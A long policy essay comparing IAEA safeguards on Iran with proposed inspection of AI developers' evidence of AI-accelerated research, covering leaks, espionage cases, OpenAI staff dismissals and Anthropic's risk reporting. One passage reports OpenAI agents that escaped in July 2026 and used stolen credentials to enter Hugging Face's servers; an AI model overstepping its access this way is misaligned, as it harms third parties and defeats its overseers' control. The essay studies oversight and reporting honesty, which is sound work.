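The Board can report a state to the Security Council without proof that the state is building a bomb. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, it only has to find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A state therefore gains much less by keeping inspectors out, because doing so gives the Board grounds to report it. The Board makes most decisions by a simple majority, so the accused state has no veto.

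The route is slow, though. Inspectors were reporting undeclared nuclear work in Iran by 2003. The Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005 and did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006. Much of the delay occurred because European governments were trying to negotiate a settlement.

The next such finding also took a long time. In November 2024 the Board asked the director general, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment of old questions about undeclared material. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated May 31, concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Iran replied in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), objecting that the agency had relied on Israeli intelligence and blaming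 sabotage for contamination at two of the sites. On June 12 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

### Secret reports in the newspapers

The agency's reports to its members leak routinely. On November 13, 2026 it circulated a confidential report on Iran, and the Associated Press reported on it the same morning in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) shows that the press had also obtained the June 2026 report. An earlier report, on February 27, named Isfahan as a place of interest because Iran had stored uranium close to bomb grade there, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day. They had been preparing for some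 time, and nothing public suggests that the report affected their decision.

Nobody has publicly shown who leaks these reports. In its 2021 letter, Iran claimed that more than 1,000 people could read them on the agency's website for governments, including some who no longer worked at their country's mission. If each of 1,000 readers independently had a 1-in-500 chance of giving a particular report to a journalist, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (499/500)^1000, or about 86%. With 100 readers, it would be 18%. Iran's proposal to restrict the reports to Board members therefore made sense, whatever its motives.

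Iran also objected to the amount of detail. Iran's agreement lets the agency publish summaries of its nuclear material, but the reports gave quantities to the gram and described the construction of plants. Iran argued that the agency needed its consent to publish the reports. The agency has not accepted this in practice. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a September report marked "For official use only", is now on the agency's public website.

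More sensitive documents have leaked too. In 2015 the Associated Press obtained one describing how the agency would inspect Parchin, an Iranian military site, using samples and video that Iranian experts would collect. Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report* quotes an Iranian ambassador's protest. Yukiya Amano, then the director general, soon assured Iran's parliament that the agency took confidentiality seriously, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Not to Disclose Confidential Information, Amano Says in Iran*.

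The leaks to the press may have done less military harm than Iran implies. The United States sits on the Board and Israel is a member of the agency, so both receive the reports on Iran anyway. A state that worries about enemies using its secrets has as much reason to fear authorised readers as leaks.

### Accusations and a finding

On November 6, 2026, Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Nine days later, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman blamed American and European pressure for the early release of reports to Western media and called it an intentional flaw in the agency's management. Both outlets belong to governments friendly to Iran.

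Iraq made similar complaints about the UN Special Commission in the 1990s, and some of them turned out to be right, so Iran's accusation deserves an investigation. No public evidence that an outsider can check supports the accusation yet.

The agency, for its part, reported on May 31, 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* notes that Reuters also saw this report. Grossi said the incident happened several years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'* reports that Iran called the accusation slanderous and unsubstantiated.

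If the agency is right, this is the most serious failure on the list, because the documents came from its own files. A state that knows what its inspectors have learned can work out what they have missed and prepare its answers. The agency has good reason not to publish the evidence, which might reveal how it reached its conclusion, but outsiders are left with only the agency's word against Iran's.

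| Claim | What supports it publicly | How far it is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted reports on Iran reach the press | News agencies quote them, sometimes on the day they circulate | Proved, though nobody has identified the source |
| The press obtained a confidential document on inspecting Parchin | The Associated Press described its contents, and Iran protested | Proved, with the source again unknown |
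| Iran obtained the agency's confidential documents | An official finding, without the underlying evidence | A finding that Iran denies |
| Western pressure causes the early leaks | The leaks are real, but nothing public links them to pressure | An allegation |
| Grossi passes information to Iran's enemies | Statements by Iranian officials | An allegation |

These documents are sometimes confused with another set. Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran's alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center* reports that Iran claimed in June 2025 to have seized files on Israel's nuclear programme, and that Grossi said they seemed to refer to the Soreq research centre. His remark does not imply that the files came from the agency.

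### After the attacks

Iran suspended all cooperation after the June 2025 war, then resumed some of it. By early 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction, according to the Sentinel Colorado. They had not returned to the bombed sites. Access shrank further after the second round of attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting were at the Bushehr power plant.

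The agency has therefore lost track of the material that matters most. It last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should verify such material every month, so by November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks in a row. They also don't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contains any nuclear material. They had been due to visit it on the day the 2025 attacks began.

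Iran's main stated reason for keeping inspectors out is the threat of more attacks. Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reports that in August Eslami demanded an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime. In November, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador told the Board that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim. At the same meeting, the four Western powers accused Iran of stonewalling.

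Confidentiality is also part of the dispute. The Associated Press reports that Iran wrote to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and stressed that nobody should disclose or exploit what inspectors learn. An inspector who found out where the uranium was would know something extremely valuable. Even if every inspector kept quiet, the agency would have to tell its Board something, and one of the countries that bombed Iran sits on the Board.

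It is impossible to tell how much of this is sincere. Iran had good reason to fear its enemies would learn where its uranium was, but it would also have reason to keep inspectors away if it wanted the option of a bomb. When the agency called the lack of access a proliferation concern in June 2026, an Iranian deputy foreign minister called the report a tool of political pressure, according to SpaceWar's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. Secrecy rules can't settle a dispute like that, and at most can take away one of a state's excuses for keeping inspectors out.

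### What an AI inspectorate could copy

A government signs a treaty with the IAEA, then makes rules that bind the companies that own its uranium plants. According to eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, licence holders must let the agency install measuring equipment and seal containers. A company can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to keep sensitive information from being physically sent to the agency in Vienna. The commission treats this as a separate question from whether the public may see the information, much as the British committee did when it asked Anthropic for METR's report in confidence.

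No treaty requires governments to make AI developers open their research records. A single country could impose this duty on its own companies, but its inspectors would have no right to enter a foreign developer's premises. The Hexapartite project suggests that rivals may accept inspection more easily if everyone faces the same rules. However, its six members were all friendly to one another, and the group had no equivalent of China, whose AI developers worry American developers most.

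Several of the nuclear rules would work for AI with little change. METR's embedded evaluators already studied Anthropic's data on the company's premises, much as paragraph 8 allows for plant designs, but they had no guaranteed right to return and re-examine it. With that right, they could have gone back when Tadepalli challenged their estimate of AI's share of the acceleration. A company could also keep its right to object to an individual evaluator, as long as repeated objections went to someone who could overrule them.

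Managed access would also let a developer hide the names of its experiments and the details of its methods while an evaluator counted how many experiments AI agents had started. IFP's proposed AI inspector would read a company's records and give only the answer to an agreed question, much like the sealed instrument that plant staff carry through a cascade hall. The six centrifuge powers considered such instruments but decided to let inspectors into the hall. Software is easier to copy and check than a radiation detector was in 1981, but an evaluator would still need to visit sometimes to confirm that the company had given the AI inspector the right logs.

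Centrifuge inspectors had the advantage of a narrow question, because a radiation measurement can show whether a pipe contains weapons-grade uranium without revealing how the rotor works. An AI inspector can ask an equally narrow question about how much compute goes to AI-run research. But an inspector who has to explain why a developer's research has sped up will learn something about its methods, even with screens and agreed inspection routes.

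Nuclear accounting also depends on uranium not vanishing. Computing time can be accounted for similarly, up to a point. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and if it can explain only 6.8 million of them, an inspector can ask about the other 400,000. But inspectors can't seal ideas or weigh them again a month later, and they can't infer research speed from computing records. If two companies used the same amount of compute and one made twice as much progress, both companies' accounts would still balance.

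This makes gaps in access more damaging. If Iran readmits inspectors, they can weigh whatever uranium it shows them, though they will still have to establish that none is missing. At some of the disputed Iranian sites, inspectors based their conclusions partly on particles left by work that had ended many years earlier. But an AI developer that deletes its logs may leave no trace of how its research was done or how fast it went. ARI's proposed duty to keep records would therefore have to continue during any dispute about access.

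The leaked reports suggest that an AI inspectorate should guard what it sends out as carefully as what it stores. It could give the detailed findings to a few named officials and tell everyone else only whether a company had crossed an agreed threshold. The Board's members would never accept so little information about Iran, because they have to vote on what to do. Officials deciding whether to restrict an AI company would want the details for the same reason, so the number of people receiving them would keep growing unless the law limited it.

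An inspectorate also needs a credible way to answer accusations, including false ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires each post to have a written description of what secrets its holder may see. The convention's *Procedures in Case of Breaches or Alleged Breaches of Confidentiality* requires the head of the inspectorate to start an investigation promptly whenever a member state alleges a breach. In 2021, Iran asked the IAEA to consider a confidentiality commission like the chemical weapons inspectorate's. For AI, the investigators should be independent of the inspectorate's head, who may be the person accused, and inspections should continue during the investigation so that a company can't stop them just by alleging a leak.

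## Whether other holders can withstand leaks and espionage

The IAEA has decades of experience keeping secrets, yet its reports still leak to newspapers. A new AI office or a small nonprofit would start with far less experience. Staff could leak its secrets, intruders could steal them from its computers, or a foreign state could recruit someone with access.

### Adding up the risk

Every extra holder makes all three more likely. It has its own staff, who talk to friends and change jobs, its own network for an intruder to search, and its own experts for a foreign intelligence service to befriend. Suppose a developer gives the same file to a government institute, a regulator, an intelligence agency and an evaluator, and each has a 3% chance of losing it in any year. If the losses are independent,

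chance of at least one loss in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.03)^4 ≈ 11%.

Over ten years the chance rises to about 70%, though the oldest files would be worth little by then. Nobody knows the true rate for any of these bodies, so the formula is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting leaks. If one of the four holders were careless and had a 10% chance of losing the file, the combined chance would be 18%. Dropping that holder would cut it to 9%, while reducing the risk at each of the other three from 3% to 2% would cut it only to 15%.

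Leaks from different holders may not be independent. If all four holders use the same cloud company, one break-in could expose everything they hold. If they hold copies of the same file, exposing all four is no worse than exposing one. A shared break-in matters much more if the developer gave each holder a different piece so that nobody outside could see the whole.

The calculation also leaves out the developer, which keeps the original. An intruder who has already copied the file from the developer gains nothing by stealing it again from a holder. If the developer has a 20% chance of losing the file in a year, adding the four holders raises the overall chance to 29%, an increase of 9 points instead of 11. A developer's objection that outside holders add risk is therefore weaker when its own security is worse.

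That argument has limits. A spy agency that has stolen a file will probably keep quiet about it, so a later leak to a newspaper or a rival would still do harm. Holders also create new secrets. A regulator with files from five developers can rank the developers by how fast their research is speeding up, and an intruder couldn't find that ranking on any one developer's servers.

### Twenty months in the comptroller's email

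The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks and holds much confidential information about them. In February 2025 the OCC discovered that an intruder was using an administrator's account to get into staff mailboxes. It disclosed the breach that month and in April told Congress that the breach was a major incident. The emails included highly sensitive details of banks' financial condition. Bloomberg News reported that the intruder had been reading officials' mail since mid-2023, covering about 100 officials and about 150,000 messages.

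JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then limited what they sent the OCC electronically, according to Bloomberg. Banks can't refuse to answer their supervisor, so they could only change how they shared information. A developer could stop sharing information with an AI institute that has no legal powers. One breach at a holder that relies on voluntary sharing might therefore expose the evidence it already has and keep it from getting more.

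The intruder found these secrets in ordinary email. A holder that kept developers' spreadsheets on a separate network could still have this problem, because its analysts would email one another about what the spreadsheets meant. The length of the breach also matters. If developers filed quarterly reports, as ARI proposes, an intruder with 20 months of access would see six or seven, enough to follow the trend.

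Evaluators face the same danger, including from AI intruders. Hugging Face, which has held early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, was one victim of the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026. The agents used stolen credentials to enter its servers and look for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted this to happen. But if Hugging Face had been holding Anthropic's research records at the time, a rival's AI would have been on the servers of the company holding them.

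### The adviser and the graduate students

John Rogers was a senior adviser in the Federal Reserve's international finance division from 2010 to 2021. Prosecutors said he gave confidential information to people who worked for Chinese intelligence and posed as graduate students, as Singh (2026) reports in *Ex-Federal Reserve adviser sentenced to prison for lying about China ties*. When the Justice Department announced his arrest in early 2025, it said the material included briefing books for the Fed's governors and information about interest-rate deliberations.

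On February 3, 2026, a jury found Rogers guilty of making false statements to the Fed's internal investigators, who were looking into whether he had shared the data (Bloomberg, *Ex-US Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case*, 2026). The verdict therefore doesn't prove everything prosecutors alleged about spying. In July a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison, less than the 60 that prosecutors had requested.

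The allegations still describe a danger that any holder of acceleration evidence would face. Experts are supposed to talk to academics, and an AI specialist at a government institute would get many lecture invitations and questions from students. A spy might learn enough by asking whether the specialist thought AI research was speeding up and noticing how the answer changed from year to year, without ever requesting a document.

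Catching the person takes a long time. Rogers left the Fed in 2021 and was arrested more than three years later. After that long, a developer's compute breakdown would be mainly of historical interest.

### A feeble theft that worked

Linwei Ding stole from a developer, so his case is better evidence about the security of the originals than about the security of any holder. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning. The files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models.

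While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own company, telling investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 the judge left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out all the espionage counts, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

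In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities, including Ding's company and an investment firm. By then he was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding in court, but it is worrying that a disorganised thief could spend about a year copying files from one of the world's most technically capable companies and keep them for months afterwards. Most other holders would have fewer security staff than Google, and some of the people trying to steal from them would be professionals. Developers also can't assume that evidence is safe just because they keep it in-house.

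### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Ding and the OCC's intruder were plainly doing wrong, but the dismissals at OpenAI are much harder to judge. In the autumn of 2026, the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential company information to an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken its policies "outside established company procedures", but did not name a recipient.

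Korbak was the one who named METR. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and he said the company told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. When Forlini (2026) asked about the dismissals for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI did not link them to METR or the break-in and said it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three.

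On October 8 the researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They described three quite different situations:

| Researcher | What the work involved | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Answering METR's questions about the break-in | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing as the investigation went on |
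| Balesni | Working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and coordinated with board members and senior executives |
| Wang | Recruiting, with access to an executive's email | She had asked for the access to end, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

The three also denied being the source for a news article about security concerns over OpenAI's Astra model. They said they had no chance to answer a further allegation, about sharing a memo at board level, because nobody had raised it with them.

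OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that the company's investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers disclosed. OpenAI has not published its evidence, possibly for legal reasons, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a rule in good faith, especially while the company is still writing it.

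The researchers' warning about a chilling effect doesn't depend on who is right. If conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." An engineer who doesn't know which answer got a colleague fired will keep the next answer short. This would be particularly damaging for evidence of acceleration because METR learned about the early "signs of life" in autonomous research at Anthropic by talking to researchers, and nervous researchers would leave out that kind of remark. An evaluator can at least say that something is missing when a company redacts a report, but nobody can report a remark that an engineer decided not to make.

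Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. But METR signed an agreement with the company in November, so that hasn't happened. The agreement doesn't show whether staff still speak to evaluators as freely as before.

### When telling an evaluator is a leak

Suppose METR asks a developer how much compute its AI agents use. An engineer who provides the figure under the developer's agreement with METR isn't leaking, and doing so takes no courage. If the engineer also describes a new training method that METR doesn't need to know about, that is a leak, even though METR means well and has promised secrecy.

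Now suppose the engineer knows that the official figure leaves out a cluster where the agents do most of their work, and sends METR the missing logs without permission. The company would call this a leak, but it is better to treat it as a safety report because it corrects an answer METR was entitled to and goes only to people bound to keep it secret. The company can fairly object that it can't let every employee decide which rules to obey. That objection is strong when an employee discloses a method, which METR doesn't need, but weak when the disclosure shows that the company misled METR.

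American law gives the engineer little protection. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, but not those who report it to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity for confidential disclosures to government officials and lawyers, but only for reporting a suspected crime or other breach of the law, and speeding up research isn't illegal. So the engineer would be safer taking the logs to a prosecutor than to METR, even though METR would understand them and a prosecutor might not.

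A contract could fill much of this gap. It could list the subjects that any employee may discuss with the evaluator, name someone who must decide doubtful cases in writing within a day or so, and promise not to punish anyone who corrects a false answer in good faith. The researchers urged OpenAI to do something similar by setting out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also help the company, because if it dismissed someone for a real leak, it could point to the rule that person had broken.

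### What protection costs

Holders and developers can choose among several remedies for leaks, and each makes the evidence harder to understand.

| Remedy | What it guards against | What the holder loses |
|---|---|---|
| No copies outside the company | Break-ins at the holder | The chance to recheck a figure later, or to set two companies' records side by side |
| Separated access, so that each analyst sees only part | One recruit or careless person exposing everything | The overview it needs to tell causes apart |
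| Security clearances | Some applicants with worrying debts, contacts or histories | Months of waiting, and many foreign experts |
| Limits on evaluators moving between rivals | Staff carrying methods from one developer to another | People who have seen how several companies work |
| Liability for leaks | Carelessness, and deliberate disclosure by people within reach of a court | Frank notes, and small evaluators that can't afford the risk |

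A ban on copies is probably the most valuable of these, because an intruder can't steal a file the holder doesn't have. The ban would have to cover notes and emails as well as spreadsheets, or the holder would repeat the OCC's experience. Even then, people would remember what they had seen. IFP wants defence and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to test those guidelines in a government facility. Weight files are so large that a deliberately slow connection can delay a thief. The percentage of research compute that AI agents use would fit in a text message, so security designed for weights would protect this evidence much less.

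How well separated access works depends largely on how the holder divides the evidence. If one analyst sees test scores, another sees compute and a third sees headcount, none of them can tell whether AI, new chips or new staff made the research faster. Dividing the work by company would hinder the analysis less. One team could see everything about a single developer and send a short finding to a small central group. A spy who recruited someone on that team would get only that developer's secrets. The central group could still compare companies if all the teams used the same definitions.

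A security clearance is based on a check of someone's past, so it can't guarantee that they won't leak secrets later, as Edward Snowden did despite having one. Clearances make sense for officials who will also see intelligence about foreign AI programmes, but requiring them of every evaluator would exclude many of the people best able to interpret a developer's data.

Besides the ban on simultaneous work that Reuters described, developers may want to control where evaluators work next. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A holder could instead pay a departing evaluator to do unrelated work for six months while the secrets became outdated. For someone earning $300,000 a year, that would cost $150,000, which a government could afford more easily than a charity.

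Liability deters people who expect to get caught and have something to lose. Ding's trade-secret counts carry up to ten years in prison each, but punishing him can't undo what he disclosed to investors. The threat of a ruinous lawsuit mainly gives an honest evaluator a reason to write less down, and a nonprofit couldn't pay for a lost lead worth billions anyway. Capping damages and reserving them for deliberate or reckless disclosure would be more sensible.

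Keeping the records at the developer, with a separate team for each company, would prevent most of the thefts described here. The holder would lose some understanding, but a tolerable amount. The developer would also control the only copy, so the holder would need a right to return, like the one nuclear inspectors have, and ARI's duty to keep records.

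## Whether developers would report truthfully

Keeping the records at the developer protects them from a careless holder, but the holder must then rely on the developer to describe them honestly. Even a holder with its own copies would depend on the developer's honesty, because the developer decides what to measure and which files to send. Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI is speeding up their development, and one company may want to do both in the same month.

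### High for investors, low for regulators

A high figure helps a company attract staff, customers and investors. Researchers want to work with the best tools, and customers may buy a coding agent that has transformed its maker's own work. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. That figure would help to sell Claude, but it appeared in a warning that people could lose control of AI, so promotion wasn't its only purpose.

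Anthropic also has a reason to want a low figure. Under its own safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI counts as an early warning, and the company plans to have certain safeguards ready by then. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists them:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for threats from people and from other AI systems
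- systematic assessments of whether Claude's behaviour matches what the company intends
- an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes put together

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to finishing all of this. If it announced that it had crossed the threshold, it would have to either admit it was late or slow down until it caught up.

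A company can please both audiences without lying because it has many measures to choose from. Claude can write 80% of the code while research as a whole goes less than twice as fast. A forum post, *wunan's shortform*, relays figures from an Anthropic system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. Heavy users of the model reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean above three. The post also relays the suspicion that these numbers are inflated.

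A developer can report inflated numbers and believe them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

### What a lie costs

A company that thinks only about money will conceal a figure if

cost of candour > chance of detection × penalty.

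Suppose an honest report would delay a new model and cost the company $500 million, and a false report would have a 10% chance of being discovered. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The expected penalty for one violation is therefore at most $100,000, so little compared with the cost of the delay that doubling or abolishing the fine wouldn't change the company's decision.

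| Terms | Expected loss from concealment | Enough to outweigh $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million penalty, 10% chance of detection | $0.1 million | No |
| $1 million penalty, certain detection | $1 million | No |
| $1 million a day for two years, 10% chance | $73 million | No |
| $1 million a day for two years, 70% chance | $511 million | Barely |
| $10 billion fall in the company's value if exposed, 10% chance | $1 billion | Yes |

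The daily penalty is the one proposed in the FRONTIER Act. It would deter this company only if detection were likely, so inspectors and auditors matter as much as the size of the fine.

For a company about to sell shares, the most effective deterrent to false reporting may be that investors can sue if it misleads them. Legislators could require companies to report the same figure, identically defined, to both regulators and investors. A company that understated its acceleration to avoid regulation would then make its shares look less valuable. This wouldn't work if the company wanted both audiences to believe the same thing, but it is cheap and needs no new inspectors.

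Executives could also face personal penalties. Under American law, an executive who wilfully certifies false company accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. If executives had to certify reports of acceleration in the same way, they would weigh their own risk of punishment as well as the company's $500 million.

It may be easier to reduce the cost of reporting truthfully. If $400 million of that cost is business lost to rivals during the delay, a rule that delayed every developer in the same position would cut the cost to about $100 million. Increasing obligations gradually as the pace rises would also help. If every safeguard is required at exactly two times the old pace, a company at 1.97 gains a lot by staying just below the threshold. If the obligations grew steadily from 1.5 upwards, it would gain almost nothing by lowering its figure a few hundredths.

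### Just under two

The figure of 1.97 is real. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to July 15. In the public version, the company reported a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

METR read the private version while working at Anthropic that autumn. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in it that its central estimate was just below two and more likely to be too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private numbers to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as about two.

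METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed about the early-warning threshold. METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

A small calculation shows how much the public wording left out. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.3, spread evenly on both sides. There would then be a 46% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, perhaps to one in three. Someone who had read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have guessed a chance close to zero.

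Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Its best estimate was below two, so the sentence was true. The threshold also counts only acceleration caused by AI, and Anthropic believed that AI had not caused its biggest recent jump, which produced Mythos. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, the company says a doubling is only a potential early warning. It is worried about a runaway in which AI research compounds, with an effect like scaling up by a factor of a thousand to ten billion within a year. Whether the July figure was 1.97 or 2.03 matters little by comparison.

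That argument explains why the risk was low, but it is a poor reason for leaving out the uncertainty. An early warning is useful because it comes before anyone is sure. The usual reason for redactions doesn't apply either, since a rival can't speed up its research by learning that Anthropic may have doubled the pace of its own. Anthropic could have redacted the private wording from public view but didn't, so presumably it didn't consider the wording dangerous by November.

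### Sixteen people and a missing answer

Six months earlier, Anthropic had relied on a much weaker measurement, a survey of 16 employees. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, used the survey as the main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's flaws.

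The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous answer of "unlikely" could not have shown that the risk was very low.

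The survey's wording was also leading. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table with the key question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five people nevertheless gave a more worrying answer than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been forecasting a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But people who answered "unlikely" might also have changed their minds if asked, and if a company questions only the worrying answers, the overall result can only become more reassuring.

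One of the five participants never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption.

METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the survey. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

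METR's most important objection was that the survey asked about AI fully replacing people, which could miss a large speedup in research. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the overall direction, research might go many times faster, yet staff could all still honestly answer "unlikely". METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research instead, and letting staff give any percentage they liked.

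### Falsehood, framing and doubt

The February sentence about the survey was inaccurate because it relied on an answer that didn't exist. This looks more like carelessness than deceit, since Anthropic itself told METR about the missing answer. The August sentence was accurate but less alarming than the private report, which makes it a mild case of under-reporting by framing. Both problems are separate from the company's honest uncertainty. Its staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, so even a fully candid report couldn't have given a single figure.

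Fines can deter false statements, but they do little about framing. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a lawyer could easily defend "not yet by a factor of 2." A holder would do better to ask for the full range of estimates and the probability that the company has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had been required to write "about 35%" in August, its wording would have mattered much less.

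Anthropic has also reported things that made it look bad. Its August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for some of its traffic for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Webull reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments would probably still support the lower rating. The company had a general veto over METR's review of the February report but let METR publish the review without redactions.

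These disclosures make it hard to believe that Anthropic conceals whatever it can. They are weaker evidence that it would report acceleration truthfully, because a company has less to lose by admitting a past fault than by admitting a trend that may require it to slow down. The August discrepancy also came to light only because Anthropic let METR read both versions, so a developer that kept evaluators out would look more honest.

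### Banks that wanted to look healthy

For decades, Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was the benchmark for loans and other financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, each bank on a panel of large banks stated the interest rate at which it could borrow from other banks. For the dollar rate in 2008, the administrators took 16 answers, discarded the four highest and the four lowest, and averaged the rest.

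During the financial crisis, a bank that admitted to paying more to borrow than its rivals looked as if it might soon fail. Managers at Barclays told the staff who submitted its rates to keep them lower so the bank wouldn't stand out. Discarding the extremes protects an average against one liar, but not against many who lie in the same direction. If every bank takes 0.3 percentage points off the rate it reports, the average falls by 0.3 points. A pooled total of AI companies' figures would have the same weakness if they all feared regulation.

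In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to American and British authorities, partly for this and partly because its traders had influenced the rate for profit. Other banks later paid much more. The penalties came years after the crisis, too late for anyone to use an honest figure.

Prosecuting individuals was harder, because answering the question required a judgement. In 2022 an American appeals court threw out the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders. Prosecutors had shown that the traders influenced the bank's submissions, but they hadn't shown that the bank was unable to borrow at the rates it submitted. A developer would have even more room to choose a convenient answer if it were asked how much AI has sped up its research. It would have much less if it were asked how many chip-hours AI agents used last month.

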